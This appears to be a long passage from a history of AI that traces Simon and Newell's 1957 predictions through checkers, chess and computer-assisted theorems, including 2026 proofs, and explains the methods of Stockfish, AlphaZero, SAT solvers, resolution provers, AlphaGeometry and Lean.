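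Some advisers feared that the report would end support for computational linguistics along with translation research. In July 1966, at their request, Pierce added a recommendation for $2.5 million to $3 million a year, divided among four or five centres.

The committee estimated that the government had spent about $20 million on machine translation and related subjects. Hutchins agrees that the return was poor, but he thinks that no more than $12 million to $13 million went to American research on translation itself, because the total included work in Britain, other kinds of linguistics and probably a good deal of computer equipment.

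American research on machine translation was already declining before the report appeared. The projects at the University of Washington and the University of Michigan ended in 1962 and Harvard's in 1964, and Georgetown received no funding after 1963. Hutchins (2001), in *Machine translation over fifty years*, writes that the report "virtually ended" American research for more than a decade. It probably did more to prevent new projects than to close existing ones, since it convinced many scientists and much of the public that machine translation had failed.

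Some American work continued, at Wayne State University until 1972 and at the University of Texas until 1975. Peter Toma, formerly Georgetown's main systems specialist, went on to develop SYSTRAN, which Lehmann (1989) describes as the most widely applied translation system of its time. The Air Force paid for a year's work on improving its Russian–English translations. *Report on Optimization of Russian-English Machine Translation System* (Toma, Kozlik and Pervin, 1972) describes that work. Research also continued in Europe and Japan.

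Existing systems stayed in use as well. Oak Ridge National Laboratory was still running a rewritten version of Georgetown's program in 1977, and Jordan (1977) called its translations inexpensive, fast and highly useful, though not of high literary quality. According to Slocum (1984), government agencies kept using machine translation because they had no other way to get information from Russian sources so quickly. Meanwhile, companies were selling systems based on the mid-1960s technology that the committee had condemned.

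## When the predicted chess win and new theorems came

The ten years Simon gave his predictions ended on 14 November 1967, a year after the National Academy's report on machine translation. No computer was then close to winning the world chess championship, and the best new theorem a machine had produced was a minor result in algebra. Computers later reached both goals, but the dates depend on what counts as evidence that a program is the better player and on how one interprets "discover" and "important" in his prediction.

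### Samuel's program and Robert Nealey

In 1961 the editors of an AI anthology asked Arthur Samuel for a paper with an appendix on his checkers program's best game. Samuel wanted a strong opponent for the program, and in 1962 it beat Robert Nealey, a blind player from Stamford, Connecticut. IBM described Nealey as "a former Connecticut checkers champion, and one of the nation's foremost players".

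He was neither, according to the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, which quotes a 1997 book by Jonathan Schaeffer. Nealey first won the state title in 1966, four years after the game. He didn't play in the leading tournaments and apparently made his reputation by beating local players. IBM's present-day account, *The games that helped AI evolve*, calls him a self-described "checkers master".

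Schaeffer analysed the game with Chinook, his own, much stronger program. The position was a draw until Nealey's 16th move, when he moved the last man guarding his back row and let the machine get a king. Chinook needed to search only 11 plies to find the forced win. The machine's 25th move, which Samuel's notes praised as a master stroke, was a serious mistake that gave Nealey a chance to draw, but he missed it. Nealey wrote afterwards that the machine had "played a perfect ending without one misstep".

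The rematch was more informative than the single game, which showed only that the program could beat a particular person once. Nealey won one and drew five of the six games he played against the program by post over five months. In 1966 IBM sponsored the world championship match between Walter Hellman and Derek Oldbury on condition that each also play four games against the program, which lost all eight.

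The public remembered the win by Samuel's checkers program. Richard Bellman, who had called Simon and Newell irresponsible in 1958, wrote in 1965 that it seemed safe to predict that checkers would be "a completely decidable game" within ten years. When Schaeffer asked an official of Canada's main science funding agency in 1992 why it had refused him money for research on checkers, the official began, "Didn't Samuel solve that game thirty years ago?"

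### Mac Hack's rating and Levy's bet

Mac Hack, which beat Dreyfus, was the first program to play in ordinary chess tournaments and the first to earn a rating. An Elo rating measures playing strength from game results, and the difference between two players' ratings predicts their scores against each other. A player rated D points below an opponent should score 1 ÷ (1 + 10<sup>D/400</sup>) points per game, with a draw counting as half a point. A 200-point difference gives an expected 0.24 points per game.

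In January 1967 Mac Hack entered the Massachusetts amateur championship, where it lost four games, drew one and received a rating of about 1,240. That spring it beat a player rated 1,510. The rating formula gives a player rated 270 points lower than the opponent an expected score of about 17%, so one such win was not very surprising. Over four tournaments that year the program won three games, lost twelve and drew three.

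A rating counts losses as well as wins and adjusts for the strength of the opponents, whereas IBM had simply asserted Nealey's strength. Mac Hack's rating put it among weaker club players and more than 1,000 points below the world champion. With that gap, the rating formula predicts that Mac Hack would score less than one point in 300 games against the champion. Computer chess was at this level when Simon's deadline passed.

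In August 1968 David Levy, the Scottish chess champion, beat John McCarthy in a friendly game at a conference in Edinburgh. McCarthy replied that a program would beat Levy within ten years, and Levy bet that none would win a match against him by August 1978. Donald Michie and later Seymour Papert joined McCarthy's side, and the stakes rose to £1,250. In 1978 Levy played a match in Toronto against Chess 4.7, a program from Northwestern University. The program drew the first game and won the fourth, but Levy won the match and the bet.

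Levy eventually lost a match 4–0 in December 1989 to Deep Thought, the predecessor of Deep Blue. In 1983, Belle, from Bell Labs, had become the first program to earn the US title of master, so Stein and Ulam's caution in 1957 was justified.

### Chinook and the solution of checkers

Schaeffer's Chinook faced a far stronger player than Nealey. Schaeffer reports in *Marion Tinsley* that Tinsley, the world checkers champion, lost only seven of the thousands of games he played in the last 45 years of his life. In 1992 he beat Chinook in a match by four wins to two, with 33 draws. They met again in August 1994 and drew six games before Tinsley withdrew because of his health. He died the following April.

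Chinook thus became champion without ever winning a match against Tinsley. Its title was the man–machine championship, which the checkers associations had created because they would not let a program compete for the ordinary one. Chinook defended the title in two later matches, but neither was against Tinsley, so the title is poor evidence that the program was stronger than he had been.

Schaeffer's group then set out to determine how the game would end if both sides played perfectly. They worked backwards from finished games to compute the exact result of every position with ten pieces or fewer, about 39 trillion in all. Other programs searched forwards from the start of the game until they reached positions in this database.

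To prove that Black can at least draw, such a search must cover every move White might make, but it needs only one adequate reply to each. A second search shows that White can also at least draw. The group could therefore ignore most positions in its 2007 proof that checkers is a draw.

A program that follows the proof cannot lose to anyone, including future players, which no match could have established. But the proof doesn't measure how well a program wins. A program designed only to avoid losing might let a beginner draw after a bad mistake.

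### Deep Blue's six games

Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, beat IBM's Deep Blue 4–2 in February 1996. IBM improved the machine, and the two played again in New York in May 1997. Kasparov won the first game, Deep Blue won the second, the next three were draws, and Deep Blue won the sixth to take the match 3½–2½. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* calls this the first time a computer beat a reigning champion in a match at standard tournament time limits. Deep Blue could examine about 200 million positions a second, more than 30 million times as many as Bernstein's program in 1958.

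The match showed for the first time that a computer could beat the champion over six games, but a win over so few games is weak evidence that the computer was stronger. If two equal players draw half their games and win a quarter each, a given one of them will win a six-game match about 39% of the time.

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) makes the same distinction and gives a later date for computers overtaking people. In 2006 the program Rybka was rated 2,902 on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list. Kasparov's highest rating was 2,851, and Magnus Carlsen later set the human record of 2,882.

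This date is also uncertain, because the Swedish association rates programs by their games against other programs, and its scale may not match the one used for humans. A margin of 20 points is small for such a comparison. The margin soon became too wide for this to matter, and by July 2020 the top program was rated 3,558, nearly 700 points above Carlsen's record.

Kasparov's title was not at stake in his 1997 match against Deep Blue. The world championship is open only to people, and he remained champion until he lost to Vladimir Kramnik in 2000. Simon and Newell had predicted that a computer would hold the title unless the rules barred it, so they were wrong only about when a computer would be strong enough.

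### A lemma, a map and an algebra

The prediction about mathematics had no such exception. A computer had to "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem", and each of the first three candidates meets some of these conditions.

The earliest new theorem came from SAM ("semi-automated mathematics"), a series of programs at a small company in Princeton. A mathematician sat at a terminal and built proofs with the computer. The work was on lattices, which are ordered sets where any two elements have a least element above both and a greatest element below both. In the whole numbers ordered by divisibility, for example, the least element above both 4 and 6 is 12, and the greatest below both is 2.

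In about 1966 the fifth version of the program derived a formula on its way to another result, and a person noticed that it led directly to the answer to an open question. Mathematicians call the formula SAM's lemma. It was new and nobody had asked for it, but the program could not distinguish it from the other formulas it produced. The lemma was not important, and its main use since then has been as a test problem for other theorem provers.

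The four-colour theorem was certainly important. It says that four colours are enough for any flat map if neighbouring countries must have different colours. Francis Guthrie had conjectured this in 1852. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois proved it in 1976, with help from John Koch and more than 1,000 hours of computer time. They supposed that some map needs five colours and considered the smallest one. The argument then has two parts:

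1. Every such map contains at least one of a list of arrangements of countries.
2. None of these arrangements can occur in a smallest map that needs five colours.

The simplest arrangement is a country with three neighbours. If that country is removed, four colours are enough for the smaller map. The neighbours use at most three of them, which leaves a fourth for the country when it is put back. Appel and Haken needed nearly 2,000 arrangements, most far more complicated. They compiled the list largely by hand, adjusting their rules whenever the computer got stuck on an arrangement. The computer carried out the second part.

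The computer therefore did an essential part of the proof, but Guthrie had proposed the theorem and people had devised the strategy. Some mathematicians objected that nobody could check the computer's work by reading it. Georges Gonthier removed most of that doubt in 2005 by completing a formal proof in which Coq, a type of program called a proof assistant, verified every step.

In the Robbins conjecture, the machine found the decisive proof itself. Boolean algebra is the algebra of propositional logic, with + for "or" and *n* for "not". In the 1930s Herbert Robbins asked whether three equations are enough to give all its laws. Two say that the order and grouping of a sum do not matter, and the third is

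*n*(*n*(*x* + *y*) + *n*(*x* + *n*(*y*))) = *x*

A truth table shows that ordinary logic obeys this equation. The hard question was whether everything that obeys the three equations is a Boolean algebra. Steve Winker had shown that the answer is yes if there are always two elements *c* and *d* for which *n*(*c* + *d*) = *n*(*c*). In October 1996 a program by William McCune of Argonne National Laboratory proved that there are, after searching for about eight days.

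McCune had chosen the program's general settings, but nobody suggested the steps of the proof. The problem had gone unsolved for about 60 years, although good mathematicians had tried it, including the logician Alfred Tarski. People can disagree about how important the answer was. Few other theorems depend on it, and it made the front section of newspapers because a computer had found it.

### Navier–Stokes and the dispute over credit

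The argument over "important" ended in 2026, when AI systems helped to settle two of the Clay Mathematics Institute's seven prize problems within three months. The institute had offered $1 million for a solution to each problem in 2000.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. The problem was whether a smooth flow always stays smooth or can develop a singularity, where the speed grows without limit in finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, gives a solution in which a fluid starts at rest under a smooth outside force. A vortex spirals inward and stretches into a long, thin shape, getting faster as it shrinks. The terms in the equations become enormous but cancel so exactly that the force stays smooth.

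About 10,000 copies of an internal OpenAI model, working as agents, exchanged 2.7 million messages and found the proof in 88 hours. Another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, then took 17 hours to write and check the proof in Lean, a proof assistant.

OpenAI's staff decided which problems to try. They gave some groups of agents the versions of the problem that required a proof of smoothness, and gave other groups the versions that required a singularity. When about 100 agents solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which leave out friction, the staff moved agents over from other problems and gave them that solution. They also used an AI tool to pass the most useful ideas between groups. People had written down both possible answers in advance, and the agents found out which was true.

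People had also devised the approach. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces it to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa in Spain, who built singularities from an infinite cascade of layers. Each layer needed only a smooth force, but the combined force was not smooth enough to meet the terms of the prize problem. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the problem's official statement, called the two mathematicians the heroes of the story.

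Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been following the same route with several AI models, including OpenAI's. They announced a singularity for the Euler equations with a smooth force about 12 hours before OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI acknowledges that they were first with that result and that it began after hearing rumours of their work. It denies that its researchers or agents saw any of their work before publication. In its announcement, OpenAI said it thought it unlikely, but could not rule out, that anonymized data from their use of its products had helped to improve its models.

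The dispute became personal. Buckmaster says he received a warning about his career in a meeting with OpenAI employees on 6 September, which gave Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* its title. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI apologized for the remark about Buckmaster's career but denied trying to deprive Alpöge of credit, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*.

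This makes it harder to say how much the machines discovered, since nobody can fully separate the agents' ideas from what came from their training and prompts. It doesn't affect whether the theorem is true.

On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge proved that a singularity can form even with no outside force. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) reports that they relied heavily on AI. They and Matei Coiculescu also proved the same for the Euler equations. Both proofs have Lean versions.

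Buckmaster had called the September results "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment", a comparison that the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026) discuss in *After Math*. It fits the shock of the results. As evidence, though, the proofs are more like the solution of checkers, because no later contest can undo them, whereas Kasparov might have won a third match.

### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

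Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger, and mathematicians have a formula that closely approximates how many lie below a given number. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed a hypothesis that would tightly limit the formula's error. The hypothesis is usually stated as the claim that all the zeros of a certain function, apart from some obvious ones, lie on a single line.

In the summer of 2026 an Anthropic employee asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the problem. It failed, as Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported on 10 August, but it raised the proportion of the zeros proved to be on the line. On 20 November Alpöge announced that he and Claude had a proof of the whole hypothesis.

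In Alpöge's account, as summarized in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The discovery was joint and involved more human direction than McCune's search for the Robbins proof.

The proof arrived as 17 million lines of Lean code, with no paper to explain them. No one could read that in a day, but a day was enough to check it. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof on 21 November, after confirming four things:

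- Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which is part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.
- Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools found that the theorem it proves is exactly the statement in Mathlib.
- Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

Two of the checkers have been formally proved never to accept a false proof, provided that ordinary set theory is sound. The checks answer the objection people raised to the four-colour proof in 1976, that a computer might have made a mistake that nobody would see. They do not show why the hypothesis is true, and the new ideas still need explaining.

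Forecasters had become too cautious by this time. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that a week earlier forecasters still expected a proof in 2035.

### An operator with no invariant subspace

A linear operator moves the points of a space, for example by rotating or stretching it. In a space with finitely many dimensions and complex coordinates, every linear operator maps at least one line into itself. Mathematicians use such lines to break a complicated operator into simpler parts.

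The invariant subspace problem is the question of whether something similar holds in Hilbert space, which extends ordinary geometry to infinitely many dimensions. If an operator stretches points by no more than some fixed factor, must it map some closed subspace into itself, other than the whole space and the subspace containing only zero?

Experts had announced proofs that every bounded operator on a Hilbert space has a nontrivial closed invariant subspace. Carl Cowen and Eva Gallardo announced one in January 2013 but withdrew it when a gap was found a few days later. Per Enflo announced another in 2023, but other mathematicians had not accepted it. On 2 December 2026 Anthropic published a five-page paper, signed by Claude, which disproves the claim by constructing an operator with no such subspace.

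*¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), a post on the Spanish mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, describes how the proof came about. On 5 November, while working on the invariant subspace problem, Claude read a construction that OpenAI had published in October as part of a result on a more modest question. OpenAI had kept the blocks of its operator separate, whereas Claude used small perturbations to couple copies of the same block and built its operator as the limit of operators based on larger and larger finite spaces.

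An internal research model completed the proof on 14 November 2026, 69 years to the day after Simon read out the prediction in Pittsburgh. Anthropic's researchers then read and confirmed the argument and wrote it up with Claude.

This proof also has a Lean version. Matemáticas y sus fronteras points out that no machine can check that a formal statement means what the paper means. Anthropic lists the differences between the Lean version and the paper, such as a factor of two in one estimate and a different kind of limit in the construction of the operator.

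A second group, Go Check Yourself, examined that question in *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026). The group rebuilt the Lean proof separately, ran it through three checkers and traced every term of the statement back to its definition. The statement does concern Hilbert space, not the more general spaces where Enflo and Charles Read had found counterexamples in the 1980s. As a control, the group removed the requirement that the subspace be closed, which makes the statement false, and Lean rejected the altered proof. The mathematician Cătălin Badea has already published a step-by-step explanation for human readers.

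### The words of the prediction

All six main candidates were new. The table applies the other words of Simon and Newell's prediction to them.

| Result | Did a computer discover it? | Did a computer prove it? | Important? | Computer-checked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM's lemma, about 1966 | Yes, but a person recognized its use | Yes, while working with a person | No | Yes, later provers derived it again |
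| Four-colour theorem, 1976 | No | In part | Yes | Yes, since 2005 |
| Robbins conjecture, 1996 | No | Yes, after a human reduced the problem | Doubtful | Yes |
| Navier–Stokes singularity, September 2026 | It found which answer was true, on a route people had opened | Yes | Yes | Yes, in Lean |
| Riemann hypothesis, November 2026 | No | Jointly with Alpöge | Yes | Yes, in Lean |
| Invariant subspace counterexample, December 2026 | It found which answer was true | Yes | Yes | Yes, in Lean |

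OpenAI's result is the first to satisfy the whole prediction if "discover" means finding out whether an important statement is true. If the word also covers thinking of the statement, none of the six results qualifies, because people posed every important problem on the list. In 1960, Wang expected choosing interesting conjectures to be harder to mechanize than proving them.

### How late the forecasts were

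The next table gives times measured from each forecaster's deadline. Under the lenient reading of the theorem prediction, people can state the theorem and help prove it, while under the strict reading a computer must find both the answer and the proof.

| Forecast | Deadline | Lenient reading | Strict reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell: chess champion | November 1967 | Wins a match against the champion, May 1997: 29½ years late | Has a higher rating than any person, 2006: about 38 years late |
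| Simon and Newell: important new theorem | November 1967 | Four-colour theorem, July 1976: 8 years 8 months late | Navier–Stokes, September 2026: 58 years 10 months late |
| Bellman: checkers decided | 1975 | Solved in 2007: 32 years late | The same |
| McCarthy: a program beats Levy | August 1978 | Wins one game, 1978: about on time | Wins a match, December 1989: 11 years 4 months late |

SAM's lemma would have fulfilled Simon and Newell's theorem prediction on time if they had not specified an "important" theorem. No computer has held the world chess championship, but counting that against their chess prediction would be unfair because they made an exception for rules that barred computers from competing.

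Wang gave no date for "difficult new theorems", so we can't say his forecast was late, but he correctly predicted what would come first. In 1977 the Dutch mathematician L. S. van Benthem Jutting finished putting an entire textbook on the foundations of analysis into a form a computer could check, which is close to what Wang had originally planned.

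## What today's game and proof programs keep from the early designs

The strongest chess and theorem-proving programs still use procedures from before 1965, usually alongside parts that none of the pioneers built. One example is Stockfish, a free, open-source chess program that volunteers have developed since 2008.

### Stockfish's search

The search code in a 2025 version of Stockfish passes the bounds alpha and beta from each position to the next, and stops trying moves in a position as soon as one scores beta or more. At the end of a line, it follows captures until the position is quiet, as Shannon and Turing proposed. Both procedures do the same job as in the 1950s.

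Stockfish searches one ply deep, then two, and so on until its time runs out. The earlier searches add little work because the last one is much larger. If each ply multiplies the work by 5.5, the figure for alpha–beta pruning with perfect move ordering, all the earlier searches together add only 22% to the work of the last one. Each search can also start with the best move from the previous search, which makes the pruning more effective.

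Different orders of moves often lead to the same position, so Stockfish also stores the results of its searches in a table. Each ten-byte entry records the depth of the search, the score, the best move, and whether the score is exact or only a bound. If Stockfish reaches the position again and the stored search was deep enough, it can reuse the result. Samuel's rote learning worked on the same principle, and Greenblatt's Mac Hack had a table of this kind in 1967. Samuel's program kept its positions from one game to the next, whereas Stockfish normally starts each game with an empty table.

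Stockfish starts from every legal move, like Shannon's type A program, but it does not search all of them equally deeply. Three of its rules show how it saves time:

- **Passing.** If a player seems well ahead, the program lets that player pass and searches the opponent's replies less deeply. If the score is still at least beta, a real move would almost certainly do as well, and the program drops the position. The rule can fail where every move makes things worse, so Stockfish doesn't use it when the player has only a king and pawns.
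- **Shallower searches.** Moves late in the list get a shallower search. If one of them turns out better than expected, the program searches it again at full depth.
- **Skipping quiet moves.** With *d* plies left, the program skips the remaining quiet moves after trying about (3 + *d*<sup>2</sup>) ÷ 2 moves, or twice as many if the player's position is improving.

Stockfish's limit on quiet moves is six when three plies are left, slightly stricter than Bernstein's seven. At eight plies it is 33, more than the number of legal moves in a typical position. Bernstein's limit applied even at the start of the search, where leaving out the best move does the most harm, while Stockfish's becomes stricter deeper in the search, as Shannon wanted. Stockfish keeps a changed form of Shannon's selective search but otherwise looks more like his type A.

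Stockfish can look up the results of positions with seven pieces or fewer in endgame tables, much as Schaeffer's group did for checkers. The full set takes up about 17 terabytes. According to Stockfish's *Syzygy tablebases*, the tables make the program only slightly stronger in ordinary play.

### A neural network instead of a formula

Until 2020 Stockfish scored positions with a much longer version of Shannon's formula. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes this version as a weighted sum of features, including material, mobility, pawn structure and king safety. Experts chose the features, and developers set the weights partly by hand and partly by automatic tuning.

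In August 2020 the developers added a small neural network to do the same job, of a kind first used in shogi, or Japanese chess. A network normally takes much longer to calculate than a formula, but this one reuses most of its work from one position to the next. Its first layer consists of many running totals, to which each piece on each square contributes a learned amount. If a knight contributes 12 to one total on f3 and 20 on e5, then when it moves from f3 to e5 the program subtracts 12 and adds 20 instead of adding up every piece again. A few small layers then turn the totals into a score.

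cp4space's *The neural network of the Stockfish chess engine* (2021) reports that the network cut the program's speed from about 100 million positions a second to 50 million. It was still a large improvement. In a test of 60,000 fast games described in Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation*, the version with the network won 24,193, lost 8,543 and drew the rest, which corresponds to 93 Elo points. Both versions had the same time to think, so this gain already allows for the lost speed.

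The developers deleted the formula in August 2023, when it was about 250 points weaker than the network. Stockfish 16.1 was the first release without it. Stockfish's evaluation function has changed, but its search is still alpha–beta.

At first the developers trained the network much as Samuel had trained his formula, to predict the scores that a moderately deep search gave to millions of positions. For Stockfish 19, the newest version, they used hundreds of billions of positions scored by a network from Leela, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, so Stockfish also draws on what Leela learned by playing against itself.

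People still choose some of the network's inputs, as Samuel chose his list of features. Version 18 added inputs showing which pieces are under threat, and version 19 replaced some of these with inputs about pairs of pawns.

### AlphaZero and Samuel's method

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, has a neural network with two outputs. One gives each move a probability, and the other estimates the result of the game, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.

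The program uses this network in Monte Carlo tree search, making many short trips through the tree. On each trip it favours moves that have a high probability, a good average score and few previous visits. When the program reaches a new position, the network scores it, and the program includes that score in the average for every position along the way. After all the trips, it plays the move it has visited most often.

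Averaging reduces the effect of a single wrong score. Suppose Black has four replies to a move, and the network scores them +0.3, +0.3, +0.2 and −0.5 for White. Minimax gives the move −0.5, even if that score is a mistake. After one visit to each reply, the average is about +0.08. But if the −0.5 is correct, Black would choose that reply, and the average is much too optimistic. AlphaZero corrects this by visiting replies that look good for Black more often. If 97 of 100 visits go to the −0.5 reply and one to each of the others, the average falls to −0.48, close to the minimax score.

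AlphaZero started with random weights and trained for nine hours, playing 44 million games against itself on 5,000 of Google's specialized chips. Training made two kinds of correction:

- It moved the estimated result towards the actual one. If the network estimated +0.2 and the player won, the error was 0.8, and training adjusted the weights to reduce its square, 0.64.
- It moved the probabilities towards the number of visits. If the network gave a move 10% but 60% of the visits went to it, training raised the probability.

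In *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues compare AlphaZero's selective search to the one Shannon proposed. AlphaZero examined 60,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined 60 million. In the preprint, AlphaZero won 28 games against Stockfish, drew 72 and lost none, under the unusual condition of exactly one minute per move. Silver and colleagues also report a later, longer match with three hours per game and 15 more seconds for each move. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839, a lead of about 52 Elo points.

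Like Samuel's program, AlphaZero learns by playing against itself and corrects its quick judgements using what it finds out later. Its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, also had a rule similar to Samuel's, under which a new player replaced the old one if it won 55% of their games. AlphaZero has no such rule and continually updates a single network.

Unlike Samuel's checkers program, AlphaZero corrects its estimates using the final result of the game instead of a search a few plies deep, so it doesn't need a fixed value for extra pieces. It also has no list of features. Samuel reported in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* that all his attempts to score positions without the usual checkers concepts had failed. He also considered learning with a randomly connected network, but thought practical devices of that kind were a long way off.

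Chess programmers never completely gave up learned evaluation. Silver and colleagues list several attempts, including NeuroChess in 1995, which won 13% of its games against the program GNU Chess, and Giraffe in 2015, which played about as well as an international master. But the best chess programs did without learned evaluation networks for decades before their programmers revived the idea.

Silver and colleagues thought AlphaZero's success cast doubt on the belief that alpha–beta search was inherently better for chess. Stockfish's later results support alpha–beta again. It kept that search method, added a neural network to evaluate positions, and, according to its developers, consistently wins the main computer championships. This suggests that AlphaZero owed its advantage more to how it evaluated positions than to averaging those evaluations during search, although the comparison is imperfect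 because the two kinds of program run on different hardware.

AlphaZero's greater achievement may be its generality. It used the same design for chess, shogi and Go, training a separate network for each game. *Learning to Play* (2026) calls it the first to show that a program can be both general and strong, and notes that nobody had found successful hand-written heuristics for Go.

### How SAT solvers learn from a dead end

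When DPLL reaches a contradiction, it backtracks and forgets why the attempt failed. Conflict-driven clause learning, or CDCL, adds a new clause that records the reason. Suppose a formula includes these three clauses, along with others that contain t and u:

1. not-s or v
2. not-p or not-v or r
3. not-v or not-r

The program has no clause with a single item, so it has to guess.

| Step | Result | Reason |
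|---|---|---|
| 1 | p is true | Guess |
| 2 | t is true | Guess |
| 3 | u is true | Guess |
| 4 | s is true | Guess |
| 5 | v is true | Clause 1, since s is true |
| 6 | r is true | Clause 2, since p and v are true |
| 7 | Contradiction | Clause 3 is false, since v and r are true |

To find the reason, the program works backwards from clause 3. Clause 2 made r true, so the program combines the two clauses and cancels r against not-r. This leaves "not-p or not-v". Only one of its letters, v, got its value after the last guess, so the program stops and adds this clause as clause 4.

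The program then returns to the point just after it guessed p and discards its guesses about t, u and s. With p true, clause 4 makes v false, and clause 1 then makes s false. The new clause is more useful than a note that p and s cannot both be true, because the new clause also applies if some other clause makes v true.

DPLL would have changed only s. If it later changed u or t, it could try s again and reach the same contradiction, up to four times in all. With 20 irrelevant letters instead of two, it could reach it more than a million times.

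*A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) dates the rise of CDCL to the late 1990s and finds it still dominant two decades later. It lists other improvements that came with CDCL, such as "watching" only two items in each clause and ignoring the clause until one of them becomes false. Solvers also choose the next letter to guess based on how the search is going, usually preferring letters from recent contradictions.

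The solvers keep DPLL's guesses and its rule for clauses with a single item, but they backtrack differently. The step that derives clause 4 comes from the 1960 Davis–Putnam procedure. DPLL dropped it to save memory. CDCL applies it only to the clauses that led to a contradiction, and regularly deletes learned clauses that do not seem useful. Many solvers also use the 1960 rule itself to eliminate a letter when this does not make the formula much longer.

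### Resolution and the provers built on it

Alan Robinson's resolution rule, which he published in 1965, does the same thing in predicate logic. It also chooses the objects, the task that had defeated the programs of Gilmore and of Davis and his colleagues. Suppose we want to prove that Socrates' grandparent is human. We assume the opposite and write three clauses:

1. *x* is not human, or *x*'s parent is human.
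2. Socrates is human.
3. Socrates' parent's parent is not human.

Clause 3 contradicts the second half of clause 1 if "*x*'s parent" is the same as "Socrates' parent's parent". Matching the two expressions gives *x* = Socrates' parent, so the program never has to try objects in a fixed order. The rule substitutes this value for *x* and cancels the contradictory parts, which leaves "Socrates' parent is not human". Combining this with clause 1 again gives "Socrates is not human", which contradicts clause 2.

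It also does not have to name any object. Combining clause 1 with a copy of itself gives "*x* is not human, or *x*'s parent's parent is human", a single clause that covers everybody. Gilmore's program would have needed a separate substitution for each person.

Robinson proved that if a set of clauses is contradictory, resolution can always derive the contradiction. But it can also derive an enormous number of irrelevant clauses first, so later researchers worked on limiting them. Two of the best-known provers that build on this work are Vampire, from the University of Manchester, and E, by the German computer scientist Stephan Schulz.

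Both programs repeatedly take a clause from a waiting list, combine it with the clauses they have already processed, simplify the results and add them to the list. A heuristic chooses the next clause. The provers usually pick short clauses, since the final contradiction is an empty clause, but every so often they take the oldest one. With this mixture no clause waits forever, so the heuristic can speed up the search without losing the guarantee that it will eventually find a proof if one exists.

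An equation such as *x* + 0 = *x* lets a program replace *a* with *a* + 0, then with *a* + 0 + 0, and so on without end. Vampire and E therefore rank expressions by complexity and use equations mainly to replace complicated expressions with simpler ones. McCune's program for the Robbins conjecture belonged to the same family. Vampire also uses a SAT solver to help divide long clauses into separate cases.

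People now use such provers much as Wang expected in 1960. In the proof assistant Isabelle, a mathematician can outline a proof and use a tool called Sledgehammer to send the gaps to E, Vampire and other provers.

### AlphaGeometry and Gelernter's diagram

Gelernter's geometry program worked backwards from the goal and used a diagram to reject false subproblems. AlphaGeometry, which Trieu Trinh and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in 2024, works forwards. Its deduction engine applies rules to the assumptions until it reaches the goal. If it runs out of new deductions first, a language model proposes an additional point, and the engine starts again.

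In the designers' example, the engine finds no proof that a triangle with two equal sides has two equal angles until the language model adds the midpoint of the third side. The model learned from examples which points to add.

The program generated its own examples. It drew random figures, let the engine deduce everything it could, and traced each result back to the assumptions behind it. Points used in a proof but absent from the theorem's statement became examples of useful additions. This produced about 100 million theorems with proofs, about nine million of which contained added points.

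The designers tested AlphaGeometry on 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. People had translated the problems into the program's language, which could not express every kind of geometry problem.

| System | Problems solved out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Deduction rules alone | 7 |
| With algebra for angles, lengths and ratios | 14 |
| With algebra and hand-written heuristics for adding points | 18 |
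| AlphaGeometry, with algebra and a language model | 25 |

The learned model was clearly better than the hand-written heuristics, but more than half of AlphaGeometry's score came from its hand-written deduction engine. Shiven Sinha and colleagues later found that an algebraic method from the 1970s, named after the mathematician Wu Wenjun, solved 15 of the problems by itself. Combined with the deduction engine, it solved 21 without a language model.

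AlphaGeometry also stores coordinates for its figures. It uses them to check conditions that its rules require, such as whether three points lie on a line. It does not work backwards, so it does not need the diagram for its earlier purpose of rejecting false subproblems.

### Language models that write proofs for Lean

Lean, the proof assistant that checked the proofs of 2026, accepts a proof only if every step follows from its rules. A language model can therefore make any number of wrong guesses without producing a false theorem. Davis's theorem of 1954, that the sum of two even numbers is even, shows how the two work together:

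1. Lean displays the assumptions, that *a* and *b* are even, and the goal, that *a* + *b* is even.
2. The model writes commands that call half of *a* *m* and half of *b* *n*, and proposes *m* + *n* as half of *a* + *b*.
3. Lean reduces the goal to the equation 2*m* + 2*n* = 2(*m* + *n*).
4. The model asks one of Lean's automatic commands to prove the equation.

If the model proposed *m* × *n* instead, Lean would reject the proof and show the equation it could not prove, and the model could try again. The last step could use the command omega, which settles many statements about adding whole numbers. Davis wrote his 1954 program for the same job, though omega uses a different and much faster algorithm.

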